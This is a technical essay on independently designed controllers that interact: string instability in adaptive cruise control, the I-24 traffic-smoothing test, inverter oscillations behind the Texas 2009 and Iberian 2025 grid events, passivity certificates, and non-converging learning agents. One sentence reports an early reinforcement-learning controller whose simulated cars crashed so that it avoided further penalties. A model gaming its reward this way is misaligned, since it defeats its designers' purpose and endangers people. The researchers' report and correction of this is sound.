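Of these tests, passivity best suits separately designed loops. Designers don't need to know how many other controllers there are, how they work or how fast they run, and adding a controller doesn't reduce the stability margin left for the others. But every controller must be passive, and so must whatever connects them. Wang and colleagues found that power lines are not passive by themselves and that the range of safe inverter settings narrows as the lines carry more power, so a device that passes when the lines are lightly loaded might fail when they carry more.

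Timescale separation requires the parties to agree on whose loop runs slowly, but it doesn't require a model. Ford's two companies had no such agreement, and both happened to choose a one-minute period. In markets where the faster firm earns more, no firm wants to be the slow one. Dealing with decentralised fixed modes still requires an architect, because finding a fixed mode takes a model of the whole system and removing it takes a new connection between parties who may not want one.

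## Adaptive cruise control and disturbances that grow along a chain of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it behind a slower car. On a single-lane road, each car's braking affects only the cars behind it, so no feedback loop connects the cars, and the whole line returns to a steady speed after a disturbance if each car does so individually. But each car may still brake a little harder than the one ahead, in which case the braking gets harder from car to car down the line.

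A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. Engineers check this with the frequency response, which gives the ratio of the size of the swing in a car's speed to that of the car ahead. The ratio must be at most 1 at every frequency, because a swing at a frequency where the ratio is above 1 grows with each car and dominates in a long enough line.

Suppose each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead of it. If the leader slows by 3 mph, the first follower slows by 3.3 mph, a difference nobody would notice in a test with two cars. Over 20 followers, the ratio compounds to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, so the twentieth follower slows by about 20 mph. With a ratio of 0.95, it would slow by about 1 mph.

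### Short gaps and slow reactions

Carmakers do not publish their ACC programs, but researchers often approximate them with a simple rule:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

desired gap = a fixed distance + T × own speed

The k₁ term corrects the spacing, and the k₂ term reacts to a difference in speed before the gap has changed much. T is the time gap, which the driver can usually set. The international standard for ACC allows 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

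Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability, which for this rule becomes

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A rule that keeps a constant distance has T = 0 and fails for all values of k₁ and k₂. Stronger reactions help, and so does a longer time gap, because the gap can shrink for a while and absorb part of a slowdown.

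Delay makes the condition harder to meet. If the readings of the gap and of the other car's speed are σ seconds old, the right-hand side rises to 2 + 2σ(k₁T + k₂). For a small k₁, this means that T must be at least 1/k₂ + σ, so a car can follow closely only if k₂ is large. But if the engine and brakes take d seconds to respond, a k₂ above 1/(2d) makes the car overshoot and amplify fast swings. The shortest string-stable time gap is therefore about 2d + σ. With 0.3 seconds for the engine and 0.5 for the sensors, that is 1.1 seconds, so if the driver chooses a gap of 0.8 seconds, no value of k₂ makes it string-stable.

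### Road tests of production cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed in steps or slowed briefly by 6 to 20 mph. They then fitted k₁, k₂, the time gap and the sensor delay to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted rules were string unstable.

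The left-hand side of the condition has to reach 2 even without any delay, but it is only between 0.3 and 0.9 for the 14 rules. Slow sensors made matters worse, but the main problem was that the cars reacted weakly. Korbmacher and colleagues blame carmakers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which leads to slow responses. These make the ride more comfortable for the car's owner but force drivers further back to brake harder.

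One of the seven models was also tested in a line of cars. Seven identical cars, all at the shortest gap setting, followed a lead car that slowed quickly from 50 mph to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph over the seven cars, or by about 23% per car.

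The fitted rule for this model predicts something similar. At the shortest setting, a swing that takes about 35 seconds grows by 28% per car, and at the longest, a slower swing grows by about 16% per car. But in a simulation of the eight-car test, the rule underestimated the growth, with the last car slowing only to about 34 mph. For the other six models, the only evidence for the finding comes from the fitted rules.

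A string-unstable car can amplify slow swings in speed and shrink fast ones, so not every disturbance grows along a line of cars. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, but that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances.

Later tests, which Korbmacher and colleagues review, mostly found string instability too. Makridis and colleagues drove five ACC cars from four makers on a Swedish test track and saw clear signs of it, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues found the same with ten cars in Hungary. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars nearly 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions.

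Tests have given conflicting results on whether long gaps make lines of cars stable. Gunter's cars were unstable even at their longest setting, whereas an analysis of several experiments in the OpenACC database found that longer gaps made lines of cars stable. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes the same conflict among field studies. It adds that most of these studies ignore whether a car is electric or petrol, which could matter because electric motors usually respond faster than engines. Disturbances also grow more slowly at long gaps, so a short line of cars may not reveal the growth.

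It is unclear whether newer cars behave better, because there is no known test of a line of 2024 to 2026 models. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the ACC in commercial cars is not string stable, and *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting the movements of lines of vehicles, describes production systems as not necessarily string stable, but both rely on tests of older cars.

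Human drivers are string unstable too, and Gunter and colleagues cautioned that ACC might still be an improvement on them. Later evidence is mixed. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* cites field research suggesting that, under certain conditions, ACC varies its speed less than human drivers do. But Korbmacher and colleagues describe a road test by He and colleagues in which three ACC cars driving between two human drivers worsened both stability and energy use.

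Cooperative ACC has the strongest theoretical support of the remedies. Cars radio their movements to the cars behind, so that a follower can react before its radar detects a change. This shortens the minimum safe gap but does not eliminate it. In the simulations of *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line at a gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4. Delay in the engine and brakes also matters. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) reports that, without compensation for this delay, a cooperative controller oscillates heavily as the delay increases, until even a single car is unstable. Cooperative ACC also needs carmakers to agree on what their cars transmit, and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that it will spread soon.

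### One car that damps the others

A few cars might be able to shrink a wave rather than make it grow. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track, and a traffic jam formed with nothing blocking the road. Stern and colleagues repeated this in 2016 with 21 cars, then switched one of them to a controller designed to drive steadily. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50 to 80% and their fuel use by 20 to 40%.

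A circular track is a favourable place for such a test because the cars form a feedback loop, whose gain is the product of all the cars' ratios. If 20 human drivers each amplify a swing by 1.1, together they amplify it 6.7 times, so every wave dies out if the controlled car passes on less than 15% of it (1 ÷ 6.7). On an open road, each wave passes a controlled car once and then starts growing again behind it. If one car in 25 has such a controller, the 24 drivers behind it can amplify whatever it lets through almost tenfold before the wave reaches the next controlled car.

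In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a group of US universities and partners, tried this with 100 cars in morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of three makes, mostly Nissans. The Nissans' controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score.

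The researchers trained the controller in a simulated single lane. The front car replayed a drive recorded on Interstate 24, the controlled car followed it, and behind came 24 simulated human drivers, tuned to amplify disturbances as real drivers do. The controller lost points for its own hard acceleration or braking, for gaps that were too short or too long, for straying from a target speed, and for the fuel used by the whole line. An early version counted only the controlled car's own fuel, and the simulated cars crashed, which avoided further penalties. The crashes stopped when the researchers counted every car's fuel and made the program look further ahead.

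The score therefore included the drivers behind, whom an ordinary ACC designer can ignore. But because of carmakers' trade secrets, the project could not read the radar on every model, so the deployed program did not know the distance to the car ahead. It could change only the two settings available to a driver, the maximum speed and the time gap, and the car's own ACC controlled its speed within those settings. A central server supplied target speeds, based partly on traffic data about three minutes old.

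Fuel economy improved by 9% in a simulation of congested traffic in which 4% of the cars had the deployed controller. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report fuel savings of over 15% in stop-and-go traffic for a version that set the car's acceleration directly. The smoothing was weaker when other drivers could change lanes into the gaps, and the larger gaps reduced how many cars the road could carry.

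### What the cameras recorded

Bad weather and server problems disrupted the road test. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans used their ordinary ACC, and on Tuesday bad weather stopped the main run. The learned controllers ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, but the server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. On Friday, 100 Nissans ran without any reported fault.

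Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues could not know how the traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars, and they considered the days too different to compare, so they examined how traffic varied with distance behind the nearest controlled car. The spread of speeds and the estimated fuel use rose with distance. In slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for cars within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

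Smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Cars close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average, and the fuel figure estimates fuel burned per unit of time, not per mile, so part of the difference may only reflect lower speed. The distance to the nearest controlled car also depends on the lane and the time of day, which themselves affect traffic. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would have separated these explanations, but the schedule did not include this. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them. The 9% saving comes only from simulation, and nobody has shown a comparable saving on the road.

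Smoothing traffic may not require a learned controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a single car with a hand-designed controller that dissipated a stop-and-go wave in dense traffic on the same road. This, too, is a single case, and waves sometimes fade by themselves.

*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025), the organisers' fuller account, offers the experiment as a model for other large tests in live traffic. Later work on Interstate 24 has moved the learned controllers from the cars to the roadside. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes several learned controllers that set the speed limits along the road. A new speed limit applies to every driver and requires no access to any carmaker's cruise control.

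## Power equipment from many makers on one grid

Neighbouring devices on an electricity grid affect one another's voltage measurements, so feedback loops run in every direction, whereas on a single-lane road each car affects only the cars behind it. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, which convert their output into the grid's alternating current. Each inverter runs several control loops, and the fastest react within thousandths of a second. Competing firms write the control software and keep it secret. A grid operator usually gets only a sealed model, which is compiled simulation code that reproduces the inverter's behaviour but hides its control rules.

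Nearly 10,000 wind turbines feed Britain's transmission grid, compared with a few hundred conventional generators, as Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues (2026) note in *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices*. Nobody can simulate every arrangement of so many devices. Even on a standard test grid with 39 connection points, there are more than 20 million ways to place ten inverters, some of which may be unstable. Huang and colleagues write that after an oscillation, operators often adjust a simulation until it matches what happened, but remain largely unable to predict the next one.

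Inverters that have worked for years can also become unstable when the grid around them changes. On 6 April 2026, workers on the eastern North American grid disconnected a 500-kilovolt line to repair a switch while another nearby line was already out of service. This left several solar plants with a weak connection, and voltage over a wide area began to swing about once every 4.5 seconds. The swings died out when operators reconnected the line. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues report in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) that an initial analysis points to the solar plants' controllers.

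### Texas, October 2009

The best-documented case of this kind began with a fallen wire. A long power line has inductance, which opposes changes in current and limits how much power the line can carry. Engineers offset it by adding capacitors in series with the line. But a capacitor and an inductance also pass energy back and forth at a rate of their own, like a weight on a spring. In a 60 Hz grid this rate is

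60 Hz × √(capacitors' reactance ÷ total inductive reactance),

where reactance measures how strongly each opposes the 60 Hz current. The capacitors on one 80-mile line in south Texas offset half its inductance, which gives 42 Hz for the line alone. The inductance of the turbines and transformers at its end lowered the rate, and the currents in the 2009 event swung at 20 to 30 Hz, according to Bainy (2022), in *SSCI Studies using EMTP*.

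Resistance normally makes such swings fade. If the whole circuit has resistance R and inductance L, the swing's size after t seconds is proportional to e^(−Rt/2L). In the turbines on this line, the generator connected directly to the grid and a converter controlled only the rotor current. Gross (2010) explains in *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions* that such a generator acts as a negative resistance for swings slower than the grid's own frequency, adding energy to them instead of absorbing it. The converter's controller increased this effect. If a line contributes a resistance of 1 and the turbines contribute −3, R is −2 and the swing grows until something breaks or disconnects.

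At 6:04 a.m. on 22 October 2009, the wire caused a short circuit on a neighbouring line. Breakers correctly disconnected that line within about 0.04 seconds, but this left two wind farms with about 300 turbines connected to the grid only through the line with the capacitors. Within 0.2 seconds the voltage passed 1.5 times its normal level and damaged the turbines, according to *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011) by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids. Bypassing the capacitors 1.5 seconds after the fault ended the swings, but by then the voltage had nearly doubled.

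The loop ran through the turbines' controllers and the line, whose capacitors are not a controller, but it was still a failure of independent design. Engineers had known since the early 1970s that series capacitors could shake the shafts of conventional generators, and they checked for that. The Texas swings involved no shaft vibration, and Gross writes that wind projects had not typically modelled swings below the grid's frequency.

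Relay manufacturers told the engineers that no existing relay could detect the condition. By January 2010 the engineers had programmed one that could. In a replay of the event, it reacted 0.17 seconds after the swings began, only slightly before the point when the turbines had been damaged. Texas later adopted a three-step check, which Cheng describes in *Managing System Oscillations in the ERCOT System*. Planners list the line outages that would leave a plant connected only through series capacitors, scan the frequency response for each, and simulate in detail any that look suspicious.

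Oscillations between wind farms and series capacitors returned to south Texas in 2017. Huang and Gong (2018), in *South Texas SSR*, report two brief events that ended without damage when protective relays acted. The wind farms' protection against such oscillations was in service both times. The grid operator had to ask the turbine makers to find the cause, and by March 2018 one maker had changed its controllers in the field.

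### Before the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The last customers got it back about 17 hours later, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel called the outage the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

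Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between devices in every cycle without doing any work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line does both. Its capacitance supplies reactive power at a rate that hardly depends on the current, while its inductance absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage. Two identical lines that share a current supply twice as much reactive power as one line carrying all of it, and absorb half as much.

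Two oscillations crossed the European grid in the half hour before the blackout. The first, from 12:03 to 12:07, had a frequency of 0.63 Hz. *The Iberian Blackout*, a study by Albustami and Taha based on the final report, says that the panel classed it as a forced oscillation, which one device keeps driving, and that the device was a converter. The second, from 12:19 to 12:21, had a frequency of 0.2 Hz and was an inter-area oscillation, in which generators in one part of the continent swing against those in another. Measurements plotted by NREL, a US energy laboratory, contain both frequencies in both episodes, with the faster one dominant in the first and the slower one in the second.

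Operators had good reason to act quickly, because in August 1996 an undamped inter-area oscillation in the western United States had grown from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds and caused a blackout. In 2025 Spanish operators connected 11 more transmission lines and reduced exports to France. They also switched a direct-current link with France from behaving like an ordinary line to carrying a fixed amount of power, S&P Global reported. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite estimates that damping rose from near zero to about 6% after the first oscillation and 4% after the second. At 6%, each swing is about 31% smaller than the one before, and at 4% about 22% smaller.

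But with the extra lines and lower exports, each line carried less current, and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, the measures successfully damped the oscillations and the voltage stayed within its permitted range afterwards.

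### The cascade

Little equipment was ready to stop the voltage from rising further. Spain's large renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed was a constant fraction of their output and did not respond to the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48 these plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At a power factor of 0.98 the fraction is about 0.2, so their absorption of reactive power fell by roughly 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) while the voltage was climbing.

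Conventional generators were supposed to control voltage, but some did not follow their targets as closely as the rules required, and the rules did not say how fast they had to respond. Operators connected reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, while Portugal allowed 420. Spain's higher limit left little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

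| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A plant transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid, and each further trip raised it again. Albustami and Taha describe this as positive feedback. A protective relay is a simple controller that disconnects its plant when the voltage is too high. This is sensible for a single plant, but when many plants disconnect at once, the grid loses the equipment that was holding the voltage down. The transmission voltage near Granada was only 417.9 kilovolts just before the first trip, well below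 Spain's limit. But many relays measured the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, where operators often could not see it, and some of their settings did not comply with the rules.

Automatic defences then disconnected customers to make up for the lost generation. They could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further.

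### What the panel says about the oscillations

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's official summary, lists oscillations among "many interacting factors", along with gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and disconnections of generators. The panel found no single root cause. In its account, the oscillations mattered because the operators' response to them reduced the load on the lines and took reactors out of service. The panel does not say that the oscillations themselves disconnected the generators, and the second oscillation had ended more than ten minutes before the Granada trip.

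According to UKERC, the final report calls the "non-effectiveness of voltage control" the key phenomenon. The panel also found that much higher inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors could not be expected to make up for generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. The operator has a stake in who is blamed, and the panel declined to assign liability. UKERC adds that the operator had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve them.

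The blackout is therefore strong evidence that protective devices with different owners can drive each other to extremes. It is weaker evidence that inverters make each other oscillate, because the panel attributes the first oscillation to one converter.

Albustami and Taha have since built a tool that estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible event and predicts which relays would trip next. In a simulation that reproduced the Iberian mechanism on a grid with 2,000 connection points, the tool identified the event that started the cascade. However, it needs the relays' settings, and operators' lack of data from inside the plants was part of the problem in Spain.

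### A test at each device's own terminals

Grid researchers want to prevent control interactions without seeing the makers' control programs. Their main approach is the local certificate, which usually requires each device to be passive, meaning it gives out no more energy than it takes in.

An engineer measures the device's admittance, Y, which is the ratio of the current it draws to the voltage applied at its terminals, at each frequency. If Y were a single number, the device would pass if the real part of Y were positive, because it would then act as a positive resistance and take energy out of the swing. The Texas turbines, which acted as a negative resistance at 20 to 30 Hz, would have failed. On a three-phase grid, voltage and current each have two components, so Y is a 2 × 2 matrix. The device passes if Y + Yᴴ is positive definite, where Yᴴ is the conjugate transpose of Y, which means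 that the device absorbs energy from every combination of the two components.

Vorobev and colleagues explain why this is enough. A swing can sustain itself only if the currents drawn by all the lines and devices add up to zero, which requires

det(Y_lines + Y_devices) = 0

at that frequency. If every line and device absorbs energy, so does the sum, and its determinant cannot be zero. Now imagine a grid that is certainly stable, with the controllers turned off, and turn them up gradually. To become unstable, the grid would have to pass through a state with a self-sustaining swing, and no such state exists. The number of devices and the layout of the lines do not matter.

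Good inverters fail the passivity test. Vorobev and colleagues studied grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. These inverters usually share the load through droop control, lowering their frequency slightly as their active power output rises and their voltage as their reactive power output rises. An inverter controlled this way is not passive at low frequencies, whatever its droop settings.

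### Frequency-dependent multipliers

Multiplying every admittance by the same invertible matrix m does not change whether the determinant is zero, so engineers can test mY instead of Y and choose a different m at each frequency. In a simplified case where each admittance is a single number, the test requires its phase to be between −90° and 90°. If the lines have a phase of −70° at some frequency and the inverter has −110°, the inverter fails. A multiplier that adds 40° to both phases gives −30° and −70°, and both pass. The multiplier is used only in the calculation, so nobody has to change the inverter.

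An earlier version used a quarter-turn below 50 Hz and no change above it, which certified only a narrow range of settings. Vorobev and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose m separately in two or three frequency bands, and the certified range grew each time. They then replaced all ten generators in the 39-point test grid with inverters, placed them at random 200 times for each setting, and calculated directly whether each arrangement was stable.

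| Frequency droop | Voltage droop | Certified? | Stable arrangements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | No | 8 |
| 4% | 1% | No | 36 |
| 3% | 0.5% | Yes | 200 |
| 2.5% | 1% | Yes | 200 |
| 1% | 1.75% | Yes | 200 |
| Five inverters at 2.5%, five at 1% | 1% and 1.75% | Yes | 200 |

*Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes m a smooth function of frequency, tuned by standard control software. With two inverters and droops between 1 and 5%, one such multiplier certified most of the stable settings. The earlier quarter-turn rule certified no settings with a frequency droop above about 0.6%. On the 39-point grid, all 50 random arrangements with droops of 1% were stable.

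Huang and colleagues review a different way to relax the test. Under the small-phase theorem, a device's phase may exceed 90° at some frequency if the rest of the grid stays far enough below 90° to compensate. A device can also pass if it responds only weakly (has low gain) at the frequencies where its phase is too large.

### Sealed models

None of these tests requires access to a device's program. Vorobev and colleagues note that engineers can measure admittance in a laboratory or by running the manufacturer's sealed simulation code at one frequency after another. However, the proof starts with the controllers turned off, and an outsider cannot turn them off in sealed code. The proof can instead start with a hypothetical passive component in the device's place and gradually blend it into the real admittance. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that if the blend is linear, only its two ends need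 checking. So far the researchers have demonstrated this on a published inverter model, not on a manufacturer's sealed one.

A grid operator would first find one m that works for all the lines and all the types of device already connected. A grid with 10,000 devices of ten types needs only ten device checks. The lines need only two checks, at the highest and lowest ratio of resistance to reactance. A manufacturer would then test each new product against m and connect it if it passed. If it failed, the manufacturer could adjust the controls or the operator could look for a new m. Manufacturers would not have to reveal their designs to competitors.

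### Too strict, and valid only in some conditions

Passing the tests is enough to ensure stability, but they may also reject safe equipment. The results in the table suggest that the relaxed test rejects little of it. With a voltage droop of 1%, the certified limit on frequency droop is close to 2.5%, and at a frequency droop of 4%, more than four fifths of the arrangements were unstable. The exact boundary between stable and unstable settings is hard to find by sampling. If one arrangement in 1,000 were unstable, 200 random trials would miss the instability about 82% of the time.

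Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad device can void the guarantee. They also left no margin when tuning the inverters, which only just passed.

The state of the grid is a harder problem, because a device's admittance changes with its output and with the voltage at its terminals. Vorobev and colleagues leave this for later research. Wang and colleagues build the grid's state into the test. For two inverters joined by one line, both at normal voltage, their condition simplifies to

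voltage droop gain ≤ 1 ÷ [2b(1/cos θ − 1)],

where b is the strength of the line and θ is the phase angle between its ends, which grows with the power it carries. On their example line, with b = 10, the limit is 0.55 when the line carries 4 units of power and 0.12 when it carries 7. In simulations at 4 units, gains of 0.3 were stable and gains of 1.0 and 1.1 were not. An operator could respond to a heavily loaded line by rerouting power or asking for lower gains.

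All these 2026 certificates also assume small disturbances. They leave out relays that disconnect a plant, so they could not have ruled out the Iberian cascade. Passivity also applies to large disturbances, and Vorobev and colleagues cite a proof that covers them for a particular type of inverter control. No comparable result covers a grid with equipment from many makers.

The two papers on multipliers model each line as a resistance and an inductance. A line with series capacitors, like the one in Texas, does not fit that model. The capacitors are passive and would pass the original test, but they shift the line's phase, and a multiplier that lets the inverters pass might make such a line fail.

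## Learning agents that never settle

The certificates for inverters assume that each device keeps the control rule it had when engineers tested it. Some controllers keep learning while they run and change their rules in response to their results. Those results depend partly on other controllers, which may be learning too. A learner that would find the best rule if its neighbours kept their rules fixed may therefore never stop adjusting.

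In game theory, a game is a situation where several agents each choose an action and each agent's result depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In a mixed equilibrium, agents choose at random with fixed probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each move has a probability of one third. A learning rule determines how an agent changes its choices from round to round. An agent's regret is its total loss so far minus the loss it would have had by always playing the best single action, if the others had acted the same. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the others do.

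### Two agents that circle each other

Suppose agent 1 controls a number x and tries to make the product xy smaller, while agent 2 controls y and tries to make it larger. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because whenever one number isn't zero, the other agent can gain by moving. Each round, both agents take a small step in the direction that helps them:

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Squaring both lines and adding them gives 1.01(x² + y²), since the mixed terms cancel. The distance from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by √1.01 each round, an increase of about 0.5%, and doubles in about 139 rounds. The pair circles the equilibrium once every 63 rounds, and each loop is about 37% wider than the last.

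With a step of 0.05, each circle takes twice as many rounds as with a step of 0.1 and is 17% wider than the one before. As the step shrinks towards zero, the spiral approaches a circle of constant size. Smaller steps therefore slow the runaway growth, but the agents keep oscillating.

This game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Similar circling occurs in other zero-sum games. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that agents using any of a broad family of standard learning rules keep returning close to where they started in such games. But learning agents sometimes do settle, as most of the pricing agents described earlier did in simulation.

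### What no learning rule can guarantee

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies "uncoupled" rules, which may use everyone's current choices and the agent's own payoffs, but not the other agents' payoffs. Independently designed controllers are usually in this position, because a firm can observe a rival's price or voltage more easily than it can learn what the rival's program is designed to achieve. The paper proves that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

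One of their examples has three players with two options each. Player 1 gains by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 tosses a slightly biased coin in the new equilibrium, because that leaves player 3 indifferent between its options. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's coin the same way in both. To stay at equilibrium in both, the rule must leave player 1's coin unchanged when the others toss fair coins, whether player 1's coin is fair or slightly biased.

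The rule therefore never pulls player 1 back towards a fair coin, and the same is true of the other two players. The growth rates of the three basic kinds of deviation add up to the sum of the players' self-corrections, which is zero. They cannot all be negative, so at least one kind of deviation does not die out.

The proof covers smooth rules that respond only to current choices, without memory or randomness. It does not assume that the players are clever or even trying to improve. Some uncoupled rules always reach equilibrium in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, although the simple rule for xy does not.

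Milionis and colleagues, in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), went further and proved that for some games no rule works, even one that knows everybody's payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this theorem rests on two strong assumptions. The game in the proof is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. The theorem also requires a strict form of convergence, to whole connected groups of equilibria at once. Without these assumptions, a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves everybody straight towards it works.

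The trivial rule requires somebody to find the equilibrium first, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium has the same defect, in the sense that a fast way for agents to compute each step of the rule would give computers a fast way to find equilibria in every game. They proved this for the trivial rule and proved a related result for a more elaborate one, but the general conjecture is open. They also showed that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

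Soleymani and colleagues found a different obstacle in zero-sum games with simple quadratic payoffs and limits on each choice. In their example, some of the equilibria, meaning points where no agent can gain by a small change, form a closed loop. No continuous, deterministic rule that leaves the agents in place at every equilibrium can also reliably bring them to the set of equilibria from every starting position. This remains true after small changes to the payoffs. Rules that use randomness, or that aim for one chosen equilibrium, avoid this obstacle.

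### Several learners on one physical system

The linear-quadratic game is a textbook model in control engineering of several controllers acting on one system. The state is a list of deviations, such as the temperature errors in several rooms. Each round, the next state is a fixed linear function of the present one plus the controllers' pushes. Each controller pushes in proportion to the state, and its cost is the sum of the squared deviations and its own squared pushes. The controllers may weigh the deviations differently.

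The usual learning method here is policy gradient, in which a controller repeatedly adjusts the strength of its responses in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest. A single learner that starts close to the best settings will reach them. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues proved in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) that two or more learners can lack this guarantee. In some games, learners that start at random points very near the equilibrium will almost surely move away from it, although no other resting point exists.

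To see how common such games are, they generated 1,000 random two-controller systems for each of many cost and actuator settings. Depending on the settings, between 0% and 25% of the systems had an equilibrium that the learners would avoid. They then ran the learning in two of these systems, starting close to equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. Both pairs drifted away and ended in a limit cycle.

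The growth rates they report for one of the systems explain the drift. At each update, one kind of deviation from equilibrium shrinks by more than half, but another grows by about 1%. A smaller step only slows this growth, as it does for two heaters that each affect the other's room more than their own. The controllers' settings never settled, but the physical system remained stable throughout, since instability would have made a learner's cost infinite and the costs in these runs stayed finite.

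The random systems had only two state variables, and real systems may fail more or less often. Zero-sum versions of the model are safer, because their equilibria always attract learners that start close enough.

### Drivers choosing between two roads

In some games, whether a learning rule settles depends on the load. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses drivers who choose every day between two roads, each with a delay proportional to its traffic. The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. After each day, a driver multiplies the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The step size ε sets how strongly drivers react.

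Let N be the total traffic, x the share on road 1 and b that share at equilibrium. If the two roads' delays per unit of traffic add up to 1, then

new x = x ÷ (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))), where a = N × ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Traffic and step size matter only through a, so doubling the traffic has the same effect on the shares as doubling ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to ε when ε is small. Near equilibrium, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). This is the one-line model with k = ab(1 − b), so the traffic settles only if k is at most 2. For two identical roads, this means a can be at most 8.

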